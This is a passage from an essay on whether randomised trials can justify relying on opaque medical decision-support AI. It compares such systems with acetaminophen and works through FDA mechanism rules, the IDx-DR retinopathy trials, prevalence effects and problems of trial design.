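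Knowing mechanisms also helps doctors anticipate drug interactions. Acetaminophen's label includes a warning that substances affecting CYP2E1, the main liver enzyme that makes NAPQI, could increase its toxicity. This is only a prediction, because nobody has established how much these interactions matter in patients. The evidence is more direct for warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Some patients on a stable dose of warfarin had a stronger anticlotting effect when they regularly took 4 g of acetaminophen a day, which doctors can check for with a blood test.

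Most of these examples depend on knowing what the body does to acetaminophen. Defenders of opaque AI can fairly cite the label's statement that the drug's mechanism is not established. But the label also details how the drug spreads through the body, how the liver breaks it down and how quickly it leaves. Doctors use that information to adjust the dose for patients unlike those in the trials.

### When large trials aren't possible

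American regulators do require an understood mechanism in one situation, when testing whether a treatment works would mean unethically exposing volunteers to something like nerve gas or anthrax. The FDA's *Animal Rule Information* describes a 2002 regulation that lets a company prove effectiveness in animals instead, usually in more than one species. The company must also show that there is a "reasonably well-understood" mechanism for how the poison or germ causes harm and how the product prevents it, and it still has to test safety in people. The FDA has approved nearly twenty products this way since 2003, including treatments for cyanide poisoning, anthrax and smallpox.

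The FDA is now extending similar reasoning to very rare genetic diseases. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby known as KJ, who had a life-threatening liver disorder, with a gene-editing therapy designed to correct his particular mutation. No company could run a randomised trial of a drug made for one child. In February 2026 the agency published a draft policy for such treatments, *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026). According to AABB's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Establishing Framework for Individualized Gene Therapies* (2026), a developer must identify a specific genetic, cellular or molecular abnormality, show that it is clearly connected to the disease, and directly target it or its immediate effects.

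In an earlier article on the plan, FDA officials also wanted developers to confirm that the treatment had reached and changed its target, and to show that patients did better than the usual course of the disease would predict. The law still requires substantial evidence of effectiveness, as the law firm McDermott points out in *FDA proposes new evidence playbook for individualized therapies*. The framework lets developers use knowledge of the mechanism to justify testing fewer patients than a trial would normally need. This is reasonable for a disease with a single known genetic cause and a predictable course without treatment. It would be much riskier for back pain, which has many causes and often goes away without treatment.

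In October 2026 the FDA proposed further guidance on gene editing. The proposal covers therapies that help different subsets of patients with the same disease (Jensen, 2026, *FDA unveils guidance for 'plug and play' gene therapies*). Developers could study several versions of a product under one application for human testing (RAPS, *FDA issues draft guidance on individualized gene editing products*). That makes sense if the versions differ only in which mutation they correct, because results from one would then be evidence about the others.

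Mechanisms may also become more important for ordinary drugs. In February 2026, two senior FDA officials, Prasad and Makary, announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that the agency would normally ask for one main trial plus confirmatory evidence, instead of two main trials. A 1997 law already allowed this. The confirmatory evidence can be a second trial, data on a related use, animal studies or "mechanistic science". Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* that former FDA officials had raised concerns about how the agency developed and announced the policy. There is also a scientific reason for caution. Beta-carotene and high-dose chemotherapy both had respectable mechanistic support, so a plausible mechanism can be a poor substitute for a second trial, especially if the first gave only a marginal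 result.

Acetaminophen couldn't have been approved as a painkiller under the Animal Rule or the plausible mechanism framework, because researchers can easily test it on people in pain and don't agree on its target. It needed ordinary controlled trials, and for some uses it eventually got them. Medical software has its own rules, but anyone who wants regulators to treat an opaque system as they treat drugs should expect the same requirement, since its developers can't offer a well-understood mechanism to justify a smaller trial.

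## Is a decision-support system enough like a drug for the argument to carry over?

Researchers can test decision-support software on patients much as they test drugs, but the results usually cover fewer situations and go out of date sooner. These differences limit the acetaminophen argument but don't defeat it. The philosophers Ratti and Zuchowski begin their analysis of the comparison by asking what an analogy between drugs and software could establish.

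### Borrowing a method from medicine

In her 1966 book *Models and Analogies in Science*, the philosopher Mary Hesse says two things have a positive analogy where they share properties and a negative analogy where they differ. People often infer from shared properties that two things share another one. In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid listed ways in which other planets resemble Earth, such as circling the Sun, and thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that they too had living creatures. But the properties he listed aren't enough to make a planet habitable, so the resemblance was poor evidence of life.

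London compares medicine and machine learning on three properties. Both are associationist, because they rely on associations, such as the one between taking a drug and feeling better or between a pattern in an X-ray and a disease. Both are atheoretic, because nobody needs a theory to find the association. And both are opaque, because people can't follow how the drug produces relief or how the model reaches a diagnosis. The comparison is weakest for associationism. An RCT shows that a drug causes the relief, whereas training a model doesn't show that the pattern in the X-ray has anything to do with the disease. Researchers would need a trial of doctors using the model to show that it causes any benefit.

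Ratti and Zuchowski reject Reid's reasoning that because drugs have these three properties and trials make drugs safe to rely on, trials will do the same for software. One reason is that the comparison is between two processes, developing a drug and building a machine-learning system, and not between two objects with a list of features. Their more important reason is that the three properties don't imply that trials will work, even for drugs. Medical researchers learned from experience that trials can manage the risks.

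Drug trials are informative largely because next year's tablet will be the same as the one in the trial, and next year's patients will absorb it and break it down in much the same way. Software may lack both kinds of stability. Neither is on London's list of features, which are being associationist, atheoretic and opaque. A doctor's hunch can also have all three, and they don't make it easy to test.

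Ratti and Zuchowski call the analogy "generative", meaning that it gives researchers a strategy to try. Their example is the physicist George Gamow, who read Watson and Crick's 1953 description of DNA and treated the link between DNA and proteins as a code-breaking problem, in which a four-letter alphabet had to be translated into a twenty-letter one. Gamow's own code was wrong, but biologists made progress by treating the problem his way. Other borrowed strategies fail, such as Lord Kelvin's proposal in the 1860s that atoms were vortices, which physicists eventually gave up.

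On this reading, the success of drug trials is a good reason to run similar trials of medical AI. It isn't evidence that a system that passes a trial will keep working, which researchers have to find out separately. London probably meant only that such trials are worth running, but some people who cite acetaminophen claim more.

### What has to surround the drug or the model

The strategy that Ratti and Zuchowski want to borrow is older than the debate about black boxes. Kimmelman (2012), in *A theoretical framework for early human studies*, argued that early trials should find a package of conditions, called the intervention ensemble, under which a new treatment has a reasonable chance of working, and the limits beyond which it stops working. Kimmelman and London (2015), in *The Structure of Clinical Translation*, developed the idea and argued that "drugs alone are not therapeutic agents".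 A drug will probably poison people unless someone knows the dose, the timing, the right patients and what to do about side effects, and Kimmelman and London see that information as the main product of drug development.

Researchers mainly look for the best value of each condition of treatment, such as the dose with the most favourable balance of benefit and harm, and for its boundaries, such as the lowest dose that works and the highest that patients tolerate. Boundaries matter because real patients rarely match the ones in a trial. If a stroke drug works best within three hours, a doctor whose patient arrives after five needs to know whether it is still worth giving. Small early trials look for these values and boundaries, and large later ones test whether the best combination helps patients. Skipping the early trials is wasteful because a failed trial at a badly chosen dose rules out only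 that dose.

For machine learning, Ratti and Zuchowski propose a "learning ensemble", which has three parts:

- **Boundaries of reliability:** who should use the system, on what equipment, and where its training data came from.
- **Performance:** how accurate it is overall and for different groups of patients, how uncertain each output is, and why the developers chose a particular balance between false alarms and missed cases.
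- **Function:** what the system outputs, what people are meant to achieve with the output, and what evidence connects the two.

The pneumonia model that London discusses shows why a system's function needs to be considered separately. The model rated patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had treated them so intensively that few died. This rating fit the records, but a doctor deciding whom to admit needs to know how likely patients are to die without that treatment, which the model didn't estimate. Developers could have spotted the mismatch by asking what the data recorded, without understanding how the model worked.

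A cancer study shows why it is important to know where data come from. In 2020 Poore and colleagues reported that machine learning could identify 32 types of cancer from traces of microbial DNA, with 95% to 100% accuracy. In 2023 Gihawi and colleagues showed that the analysis was badly flawed. Many of the sequences labeled microbial were probably human, mislabeled because databases of microbes are contaminated with human DNA. Some of the microbes that the model relied on had never been found in people, and a few live only in extreme environments. A biologist could tell from these microbes that something was wrong, so theory is still useful for checking a black box that contains no theory itself.

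Ratti and Zuchowski want this information to help a hospital judge whether a system works where its developers tested it and whether it will work in the hospital's own clinics. Their framework is sensible, but it is mostly a guide to what developers should document, drawn from existing reporting guidelines for medical AI. They don't specify how strong the evidence must be that an accurate output leads to better care.

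### A worked case: IDx-DR

*A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare* (McCradden, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) applies the intervention ensemble to AI more directly. London is one of its four authors. The paper lists six things that people need to know about a system before using it, and illustrates them with IDx-DR, which checks for diabetic retinopathy, a form of retinal damage that can cause blindness. Doctors can treat the condition if they find it early, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have eye examinations as often as they should.

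IDx-DR lets an ordinary clinic do the screening. Staff photograph both eyes, and within seconds the software reports either that the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see a specialist, or that it hasn't detected this and the patient should return in a year. No doctor checks the photographs at that point. In April 2018 it became the first diagnostic AI the FDA authorised to work without a clinician's interpretation. It is now called LumineticsCore, according to the review *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*. Another review, *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, cites the manufacturer's figure of more than 1,000 clinics using it.

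The authorisation followed a trial reported in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). The researchers enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary-care sites. Staff who had never photographed an eye received four hours of training. Expert photographers then took more detailed images of the same patients, and specialists at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded them without seeing the software's results. The company that makes IDx-DR paid for the study, but an outside firm held the software so that the company couldn't alter it.

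The researchers could compare the two sets of results for 819 people. The system flagged 173 of the 198 who had more than mild retinopathy and cleared 556 of the 621 who didn't. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom it flags) was 87.2%, and its specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it clears) was 90.7%.

To succeed, the system needed a sensitivity reliably above 75% and a specificity reliably above 77.5%, and it comfortably exceeded both. The paper's abstract gives higher targets of 85% and 82.5% and reports that the system exceeded them. The best estimates did, but the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could well be below 85%. If the system had also been wrong about all 40 participants whose expert grading was missing, sensitivity would have been about 81%. That still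 compares well with eye specialists, who found 33% to 73% of cases in earlier studies when they examined patients' eyes directly.

The table sets McCradden and colleagues' six elements beside the use of acetaminophen that has the best evidence.

| Element | Acetaminophen for pain after surgery | IDx-DR |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Relief of short-lived pain | Finding retinopathy in primary care so that patients reach a specialist |
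| Task | Halve the pain for four to six hours | Report whether there is more than mild retinopathy |
| Benchmark | Better than placebo | Sensitivity above 75% and specificity above 77.5% |
| Groups of patients | No clear extra benefit for under-twos who also had an opioid | No significant difference by sex, race or ethnicity |
| Limits | At most 4 g a day for an adult | Adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, with a set camera and trained operator |
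| Monitoring | Reports of poisoning and other harm | No published plan that McCradden and colleagues could find |

IDx-DR does well on most rows, and its developers defined its use more precisely than anyone had defined acetaminophen's in 1955. But its trial measured agreement with experts, while the surgical trials measured pain, which is what patients care about. McCradden and colleagues point out that nobody had yet tested whether the system gets patients to specialists sooner or saves their sight. Other research shows that early detection of retinopathy prevents blindness, so the system probably benefits patients if they attend their specialist appointments, though this is an inference. The trial falls short of what defenders of black boxes usually mean by clinical validation.

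### A molecule stays the same

Acetaminophen is still the molecule that Morse made in 1878, but a company can replace a decision-support model overnight or change it by retraining it on new data. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (Bürger, Besouw and colleagues, 2026) points out that clinical practice and patient populations also change after an AI device goes on sale, so researchers have to keep collecting evidence about how well it performs.

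The obvious way to keep a trial's results applicable to medical software is to stop the software changing. The makers of IDx-DR locked it before the trial, so the FDA authorised the same version that the researchers had tested. A hospital could treat each later version as a new product. Drug companies also change how they make their tablets, and regulators may then ask them to show that the new tablets put the same amount of the drug in patients' blood.

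If two tablets put the same amount of acetaminophen in the blood, they will almost certainly relieve the same amount of pain. Software has no equally good substitute for a new trial. Developers can run a new model on stored images in an afternoon, but the score may not predict how it performs in a clinic. An almost identical version of IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory data set, ten percentage points higher than in the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the trial's less experienced photographers and partly to its more demanding expert grading. But if developers had to run a new trial after every update, hospitals would have to keep using old versions while better ones were being tested.

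Locking the software also doesn't protect it from changes around it. A hospital may buy a new scanner, update its records system or start treating different patients. If developers retrain a model on data that its own recommendations have shaped, its mistakes can reinforce themselves. Outside changes can affect drugs too. Penicillin is the same molecule it was in the 1940s, but many bacteria have evolved resistance to it, so doctors monitor resistance and change what they prescribe. A changing environment therefore doesn't rule out clinical testing, but acetaminophen is an unusually easy case because pain and fever don't evolve to resist it.

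### Hospitals differ more than bodies do

A tablet that works in Boston will probably work in Berlin, because human livers and nerves are much alike. But hospitals use different scanners, record the same illness under different codes and order tests for different reasons, and a model may depend on any of these. McCradden and colleagues describe a model for finding a lung condition on X-rays that was considerably more accurate when the patient already had a chest tube, a treatment for the condition. It would be less accurate for undiagnosed patients, who need it most.

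A German study shows how much the setting can matter. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, used the system on 875 patients at a specialist diabetes hospital. Unlike in the American trial, staff didn't use drops to widen the patients' pupils and couldn't take new photographs if the software rejected the first set. The software gave a result for only 63.4% of patients, compared with 96.1% in the American trial, where almost a quarter of patients needed the drops and many needed several attempts.

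Small changes in working practice had large effects. Only 32% of patients with the narrowest pupils, under 3 mm, got a result. A medical student's share of unusable photographs fell from 47% on the first day to none on the fourth, then rose to 19% after a break of more than six months. These failures are the software equivalent of giving a drug at the wrong dose, which is why the camera, the drops and the operator's training belong in the ensemble.

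Even when the software did give a result, it matched the eye doctor's grade exactly in only 54% of cases. It rated the disease as more severe in 41% and as less severe, which is the more dangerous error, in about 5%. Some of the higher ratings may reflect disease the doctor missed, because the comparison was with one doctor's examination, and such examinations miss a lot of retinopathy. But when the doctors graded the photographs and disagreed with the software, their grades were usually lower too, so missed disease is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

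A system's measured accuracy also depends on the choice of expert standard. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a review of AI for diabetic retinopathy, describes a Dutch study in which IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 91% under one grading scheme and 68% under another. The software and patients were the same, but the schemes had different definitions of disease that needed a referral.

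Defenders of the drug comparison can reasonably reply that bodies also vary, which is why newborns need a different dose of acetaminophen, and that developers can test software at many sites just as drug companies do. Unlike with a drug, a hospital can also run a model on its own patients for a few months without showing anyone the results, then compare the outputs with what the doctors eventually found and decide whether to switch it on. This is a substantial advantage because it costs little and puts no patient at risk, but it can measure only accuracy, since nobody acts on the output.

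### The same accuracy with rarer disease

A system can also become less useful in a new place without becoming less accurate. Suppose two clinics each use a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity on 1,000 patients. The disease affects 10% of the patients at one clinic and 1% at the other.

| | 10% have the disease | 1% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 10 |
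| Correct positive results | 90 | 9 |
| Patients without the disease | 900 | 990 |
| False positive results | 90 | 99 |
| Chance that a positive result is right | 90 in 180, or 50% | 9 in 108, or about 8% |

The model makes mistakes at the same rate in both clinics, but where the disease is rare, far more of the patients are healthy, so false positives far outnumber true ones. A doctor who moved to the second clinic and kept trusting positive results as before would send eleven healthy patients for further tests for every sick one. Negative results are slightly more trustworthy there, since only one of the 892 patients the model clears has the disease.

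The share of IDx-DR's positive results that are right also depends on prevalence. In the American trial, about 73% were right, but roughly 24% of participants had more than mild retinopathy. The researchers had recruited extra people with poorly controlled diabetes to be sure of enough cases. Among the other 500 participants, 97 had the disease, or about 19%. With the same sensitivity and specificity, about 69% of positive results would be right in that group, and about 33% in a clinic where 5% of patients had the disease. This might still be acceptable, because a false alarm leads only to an appointment with an eye specialist, but it would be much less acceptable if the next step were surgery.

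The usefulness of both drugs and software depends on how common the disease is among the patients. If a drug prevents a quarter of heart attacks, it prevents 25 among 1,000 people with a 10% risk, but only two or three among 1,000 people with a 1% risk, and the side effects may be just as common in both groups. Doctors have long allowed for this when they prescribe. They can do the same with software, without knowing how the model works, if they know its sensitivity and specificity and how common the disease is among their patients. Sensitivity and specificity may also change from place to place, because places with less disease tend to have milder cases, which are harder to detect.

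### One treatment or many outputs

Everyone in the active group of an acetaminophen trial takes the same substance, whereas a model may give every patient a different answer. In *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, the philosopher Berman Chan bases a reply to London on this difference. A psychiatrist who prescribes lithium doesn't know how it works, but she does know why she is giving it to this patient: he has unstable moods, he resembles the people in the trials, and a known share of them improved. If an opaque system recommends a treatment, she may learn how likely the treatment is to succeed, but not which facts about the patient led to the recommendation.

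Chan makes an exception, which covers many real cases, for recommendations that the doctor can confirm herself, perhaps by finding good trials of the suggested drug in patients like hers. The doctor is then using the system as a "co-pilot", much as a writer uses a spellchecker. The objection therefore applies mainly when a system recommends something she can't check, such as a drug that nobody has tested for the patient's illness. London, who wants each system limited to validated tasks, would also be wary of such a recommendation.

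For a system like IDx-DR, the difference from a drug is small. It has two possible results, apart from a message that the photographs aren't good enough, and many patients in the trial received each. The difference grows with the number of possible results. For example, a trial might find that fewer patients die when doctors follow a system's advice about which of ten antibiotics to prescribe. The system might choose well when it recommends nine of the drugs and badly when it recommends the tenth, which it does for one patient in fifty. The harm wouldn't be visible in the average result, and there might be too few of those patients for a separate analysis to detect it.

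Drug trials also measure average effects, and nobody can predict which patients acetaminophen will help after surgery. Researchers have tested treatments that differ from patient to patient, too. Doctors adjust each person's warfarin dose according to blood tests, and trials of this dosing rule have shown that it prevents strokes. Trials could test a model in the same way. One difference is that doctors can read the warfarin rule, unlike an opaque model, and notice when it gives an absurd answer.

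Stier (2026), in *Lost in digitalization*, distinguishes two kinds of personalised medicine. In indirect personalisation, doctors sort patients into groups and give each group the treatment that suits it best. In direct personalisation, they adjust the treatment to a single person. Trials fit the indirect kind well because researchers can measure a group's average outcome. The more a model tailors its advice to one patient, the less a doctor can learn from a trial about that particular advice, although researchers can still test whether patients do better overall when doctors follow the system.

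### Advice works through people

Acetaminophen acts on a patient who has swallowed it whether or not her doctor believes in it, but a decision-support system's recommendation does nothing until somebody acts on it. McCradden and colleagues cite research finding that Sepsis Watch's success depended heavily on nurses, who pressed the medical teams to respond to its warnings. They also mention cancer-detection software that reliably found abnormalities on scans without helping patients. Many of the abnormalities were harmless, so finding them led to anxiety and unnecessary tests.

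People can also follow advice too readily. Stier doubts that leaving the final decision to doctors, often given as the reason a system is safe, will be much of a safeguard in practice. Stier argues that doctors tend to assume the computer knows best, that the systems are too complicated for them to correct, and that hospitals may have commercial reasons to go along with the output. Stier offers this as a warning rather than an empirical finding, but it is plausible enough to be worth measuring. It suggests that the same software could help in one hospital and do harm in another where the staff are busier or more deferential.

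A drug's effects also depend on how people use it, as accidental overdoses of acetaminophen show, so the contrast with software is weaker than it first appears. Researchers can include human behaviour in a software trial by giving the system to some clinicians and comparing their patients with those of clinicians who don't use it. The result applies to the software and its users together, so it may not hold for users with different training. This is one reason Ratti and Zuchowski want developers to specify who should use a system.

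Advice also differs from a tablet in that people expect reasons for it, especially if it affects who gets what, and a trial can't supply those reasons. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* notes that many medical decisions involve sharing out limited resources. If a hospital used an opaque model to decide which patients get the last intensive-care beds, a trial might show that more patients survive, but it couldn't show that the policy is fair. A family who asked why their father was refused a bed would deserve a better answer than the trial result. The history of acetaminophen doesn't help with this, because nobody has to justify one patient's painkiller to the patients who didn't get one.

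### Somebody chose to build the model that way

The developer of a diagnostic model decides what kind of model to build, whereas in 1955 nobody could choose a version of acetaminophen with a known mechanism. *The Three Ghosts of Medical AI* (Quinn, Jacobs and colleagues, 2020) points out that people can design models to be interpretable from the start, and argues that health care should use them by default. The paper would accept post hoc explanations of a black box only if researchers had justified the method in theory and tested it in practice.

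IDx-DR, the best-known autonomous diagnostic system, is only partly opaque. Its developers built separate detectors for the signs that eye doctors look for, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits, and trained another algorithm to combine the detectors' outputs, rather than training one large network to go straight from photographs to a diagnosis. Most of the detectors are neural networks, so nobody can follow every step, but the overall design reflects more than a century of knowledge about the disease. The system's success is therefore weak evidence for trusting systems that are completely opaque.

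One reply is that if a trial shows patients do better with an opaque system than with ordinary care, the result is equally strong whether or not the developer could have built something else. McCradden and colleagues take this view. They regard interpretability as desirable but neither necessary nor sufficient for responsible use, and say they want AI to meet the same standards as other treatments. Quinn and colleagues would agree that interpretability isn't sufficient, since they also call for clinical validation. They cite a review in which 94% of 516 studies of AI for medical images hadn't completed even the first stage of that validation.

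Building a model also gives people only partial knowledge of how it works. Engineers choose a network's structure and training method, but training sets its millions of connections, and working out what they do requires further research. That research should be easier than pharmacology because researchers can inspect every connection and repeat any experiment exactly, which they can't do with a living brain.

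This difference matters most for what a hospital should buy. It makes "we don't know how acetaminophen works either" a poor excuse for a developer who never tried to build an interpretable system, though doctors may still be right to use a validated black box when there is nothing better. The developer should be able to show that a simpler model would have served patients less well. Whether simpler models usually do worse is disputed.

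### Models with no single indication

The discussion so far has assumed a system with a defined job. A general-purpose language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, can summarise a patient's notes, suggest a diagnosis, check for drug interactions and draft a letter to a relative. The frameworks above don't fit it easily. According to Kimmelman and London, when regulators approve a drug, they validate information about how to use it "for a specific indication in a rigidly defined population". McCradden and colleagues leave generative models to future work.

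Each of the six elements is harder to specify for a model that gives open-ended advice. It has no single use, so no single benchmark can test it. Sensitivity and specificity make sense for a system that answers yes or no, but not for three paragraphs of advice that may be correct except for one dangerous sentence. The output can change with the wording of the question, so a doctor's phrasing, like a drug's dose, can affect the result. The users might be specialists, students or frightened patients at home. And the company that runs the model may replace it several times during a two-year trial.

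Ratti and Zuchowski's distinction between output and purpose suggests an approach. Researchers can validate a language model for a specific purpose, though not for medicine as a whole. A hospital could fix the model's version, its instructions and the records it can see, and then test whether it helps emergency doctors catch drug interactions. If it does, the hospital has evidence about that setup for that task, but very little evidence about whether the same model can advise on chemotherapy.

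Acetaminophen is quite a good precedent here, but it supports more caution than those who cite it intend. Like a language model, it is a general-purpose product that people use for many complaints, often without consulting anyone. Doctors recommended it for acute back pain partly because it worked for other kinds of pain, until the PACE trial showed that it didn't help. People could easily make the same mistake by trusting a language model on one subject because its answers on another impressed them. This mistake may be even harder to notice, because the model writes just as fluently about subjects nobody has tested it on.

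No one can test a drug or a language model for every possible use. Doctors often prescribe a drug for a condition that isn't on its label, relying on what they know about related conditions and the drug's effects in the body. They have much less knowledge of this kind about language models. Two medical questions that look similar to a doctor may differ for the model, so it may answer one well and the other badly. Until researchers better understand which of a model's abilities predict others, a hospital has good reason to start with uses where a doctor can quickly check the answer, and to ask for a trial before relying on the model for other uses.

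## What can a clinical trial of decision support show, and what have the trials found?

A randomised trial can show whether patients do better when their clinicians have a decision-support system, even if nobody can explain the system's outputs. Most published trials favour the AI, but they usually measure how much disease clinicians detect or how quickly they work. The few large trials that measured patients' health had mixed results.

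### What random assignment secures

If a hospital let its doctors decide when to use a new system, the best-organised doctors might use it most, and their patients might have done better anyway. Random assignment removes this problem because a patient's age, wealth, severity of illness and even factors nobody thought to record no longer affect whether she gets AI-assisted care. Genin and Grote think this reasoning carries over fairly directly from drugs to software.

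Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) argue in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that regulators should demand evidence for the conclusions institutions draw from AI outputs. But they accept that a randomised trial can be strong evidence of benefit without a complete explanation of the model's internal workings. The acetaminophen argument rests largely on the same claim.

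A successful trial supports a conclusion about only one intervention, one outcome and one setting. The intervention is the model, the clinicians and the workflow together. Doctors in the trial may ask patients for missing information or reject bad recommendations, so a good result doesn't mean that every diagnosis the model produced was sound, or that the model could safely work alone.

### Counting clinicians as well as patients

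Patients who see the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, because some clinicians are more skilled or more cautious than others. Statisticians measure this with the intra-clinician correlation, the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between clinicians. This correlation matters most when researchers assign each clinician, with all their patients, to use the system or work without it.

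Suppose 10 clinicians treat 100 patients each and the correlation is 0.05. The "design effect" is the factor by which the similarity between patients reduces the information in the trial:

design effect = 1 + (patients per clinician − 1) × correlation = 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95

Dividing 1,000 patients by 5.95 gives about 168, so the trial provides roughly as much information as one with 168 patients whose results were independent. The table compares this trial with two alternatives at the same correlation.

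| Clinicians | Patients each | Total patients | Design effect | Equivalent independent patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 5.95 | about 168 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 50.95 | about 196 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.45 | about 690 |

Recruiting more clinicians helps far more than recruiting more patients. Ten times as many patients adds almost nothing, and with only ten clinicians the last column can never exceed 200. Early researchers mostly recruited many patients and few clinicians. Of the seven completed trials that Genin and Grote discuss, five had between four and eight clinicians, though most had large numbers of patients.

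With so few clinicians, chance can also put the best ones in the same group. If researchers randomly split three senior and three junior doctors into two groups of three, all three seniors will land in the same group one time in ten. Genin and Grote prefer to assign patients to doctors first and then randomise each patient to care with or without the AI. This compares each doctor with herself and removes most of the penalty in the table. But a doctor may apply what she learns from the software to patients treated without it, which makes the software look less useful.

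The effect of AI advice can also depend on the clinician's experience. Genin and Grote describe a study by Tschandl and colleagues in which dermatologists diagnosed skin cancer with AI help. The less experienced dermatologists accepted advice that contradicted them even when they had felt very sure, and on the whole they benefited a lot. The experienced ones gained little, and when they changed a diagnosis they had been confident in, they tended to switch to a wrong one. A trial with mainly junior doctors would therefore make such a system look more useful than it would be in a department of senior doctors.

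### Competing with the machine

People in a comparison group sometimes try harder because they know they are competing with something new. Researchers call this the "John Henry effect", after the railway worker in American folklore who worked himself to death racing a steam drill. Doctors without the software might show this effect, while doctors with it might become more alert or might relax and rely on it.

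Drug researchers deal with such problems by giving the comparison group a placebo. Wang and colleagues tried this in a 2020 trial of software that marks possible polyps (growths in the bowel) during a colonoscopy. They built a sham system that put alert boxes on bubbles, faeces and folds in the bowel wall. A senior colleague watched the alerts on a second screen and pointed them out to the operating doctor with a laser, so the doctor couldn't tell which system was running.

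Genin and Grote admire the care that went into the sham design but think it backfired. Unlike a sugar pill, a false alert distracts the doctor, so the trial compared AI help with something that made the doctor's work harder. That would exaggerate the software's benefit and might put patients in the sham group at risk. Genin and Grote suggest having a human expert in another room generate the alerts for the comparison group. Such a trial would show whether the AI is better than a second doctor, which is a much harder test than whether it is better than nothing. They also suggest giving every doctor the real system but varying how often it intervenes.

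Blinding is probably less important here than in a painkiller trial, where patients report their own pain. A doctor who uses the software in ordinary practice knows it is on, so her reaction to it is part of the effect a hospital wants to measure. But doctors may concentrate harder while researchers are watching a new system, then come to ignore it or depend on it. Genin and Grote recommend running trials for longer than a few weeks and checking whether the effect changes over time.

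### What the trial counts

Researchers who test decision support often measure surrogate endpoints, such as correct diagnoses. Colonoscopy is the best-studied example. Doctors who use polyp-detecting software find more adenomas, the polyps that can become cancer, but many of the extra ones are tiny. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a narrative review, reports that these doctors also remove 39% more hyperplastic polyps, which are mostly harmless, and that nobody yet knows whether the software reduces deaths from bowel cancer.

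Finding adenomas is still a reasonable measure, because patients whose doctors find more of them are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. But researchers established that link mainly by studying doctors who found adenomas through careful inspection. As with the drugs for extra heartbeats, the link may not hold for the additional tiny adenomas that doctors find with software.

A trial can also measure time saved, but Mukundan and colleagues point out that showing AI-written summaries save doctors time would not show that the summaries are safe. They cite an evaluation in which GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, summarized 100 emergency department visits. The summaries left out clinically relevant information in 47% of cases and contained invented details in 42%, although reviewers judged the average potential for harm to be low.

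Kaul and Khurshid (2026) argue in *Position* that the problem extends to how developers build and test medical AI in general. They say developers concentrate on diagnosis and prognosis and seldom use records of what happened to patients after treatment. They compare this with medicine before the 1990s, when researchers relied too heavily on measures such as blood chemistry.

### A good average that hides harm

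A trial can measure the right outcome and still miss harm to a minority of patients. Suppose doctors make errors in 10% of cases without a system. With it, their error rate falls to 6% for 900 patients but rises to 25% for 100 others, perhaps because few people like them were in the training data.

| Patients | Errors without the system | Errors with the system | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 who benefit | 90 | 54 | 36 fewer |
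| 100 who are harmed | 10 | 25 | 15 more |
| All 1,000 | 100 | 79 | 21 fewer |

A trial large enough to measure these rates would show 21 fewer errors per 1,000 patients, and the researchers could truthfully report a success. Analyzing the 100 patients separately would show that their doctors made two and a half times as many errors, but the researchers would have to know which patients to separate. They may think to check women over 80, but they probably won't think to check people whose scans came from one old machine.

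Checking every possible group isn't a good solution either, because at the usual threshold for statistical significance, 20 comparisons will produce one false alarm on average even if the system harms nobody. Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing a few groups in advance, based on where the model did worst on stored data, and recruiting extra patients from those groups.

### How many trials there are

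In *When medical AI is lifesaving* (April 2024), Topol counted 88 published randomised trials of medical AI, none of which aimed mainly to reduce deaths. Three newer reviews cover different parts of the field.

*Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026) includes 54 trials from a search up to January 2026. This is fewer than Topol's count because its criteria were narrower and excluded, for example, studies conducted only in radiology departments. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Ang and colleagues, 2026) covers 31 trials in heart disease. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) is limited to systems that advised clinicians during real care, and includes only nine studies, six of them randomised.

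| Review | Studies | Main result | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceccarelli and colleagues | 54 trials | 40 favourable, 9 neutral, 4 mixed, 1 unfavourable | Very different systems and comparisons |
| Ong and colleagues | 31 trials | 22 favourable, 9 with no significant effect | Mostly process measures; only 7 trials at low risk of bias |
| Taj and colleagues | 6 trials and 3 other studies | Care processes improved consistently | Little randomised evidence on patients' health |

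In the first two reviews, between 70% and 75% of the trials were favourable, whereas about half of drugs fail in their large late trials. The difference is more likely due to developers of medical AI aiming at easier targets than to medical AI being more dependable than new drugs. A system that points at polyps, for example, will usually lead doctors to find more of them. Researchers may also be slower to publish disappointing results. Ong and colleagues couldn't check this because they had too few comparable trials.

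The count of 40 favourable trials is also less relevant to decision support than it looks. Of the 54 trials Ceccarelli and colleagues reviewed, 22 tested conversational or adaptive programs, many of which coach patients directly. Twelve of the 54 compared the AI with a waiting list or no treatment. Only 15 tested systems that predict risk or recommend decisions, and their results varied with how well hospitals fitted the system into their work.

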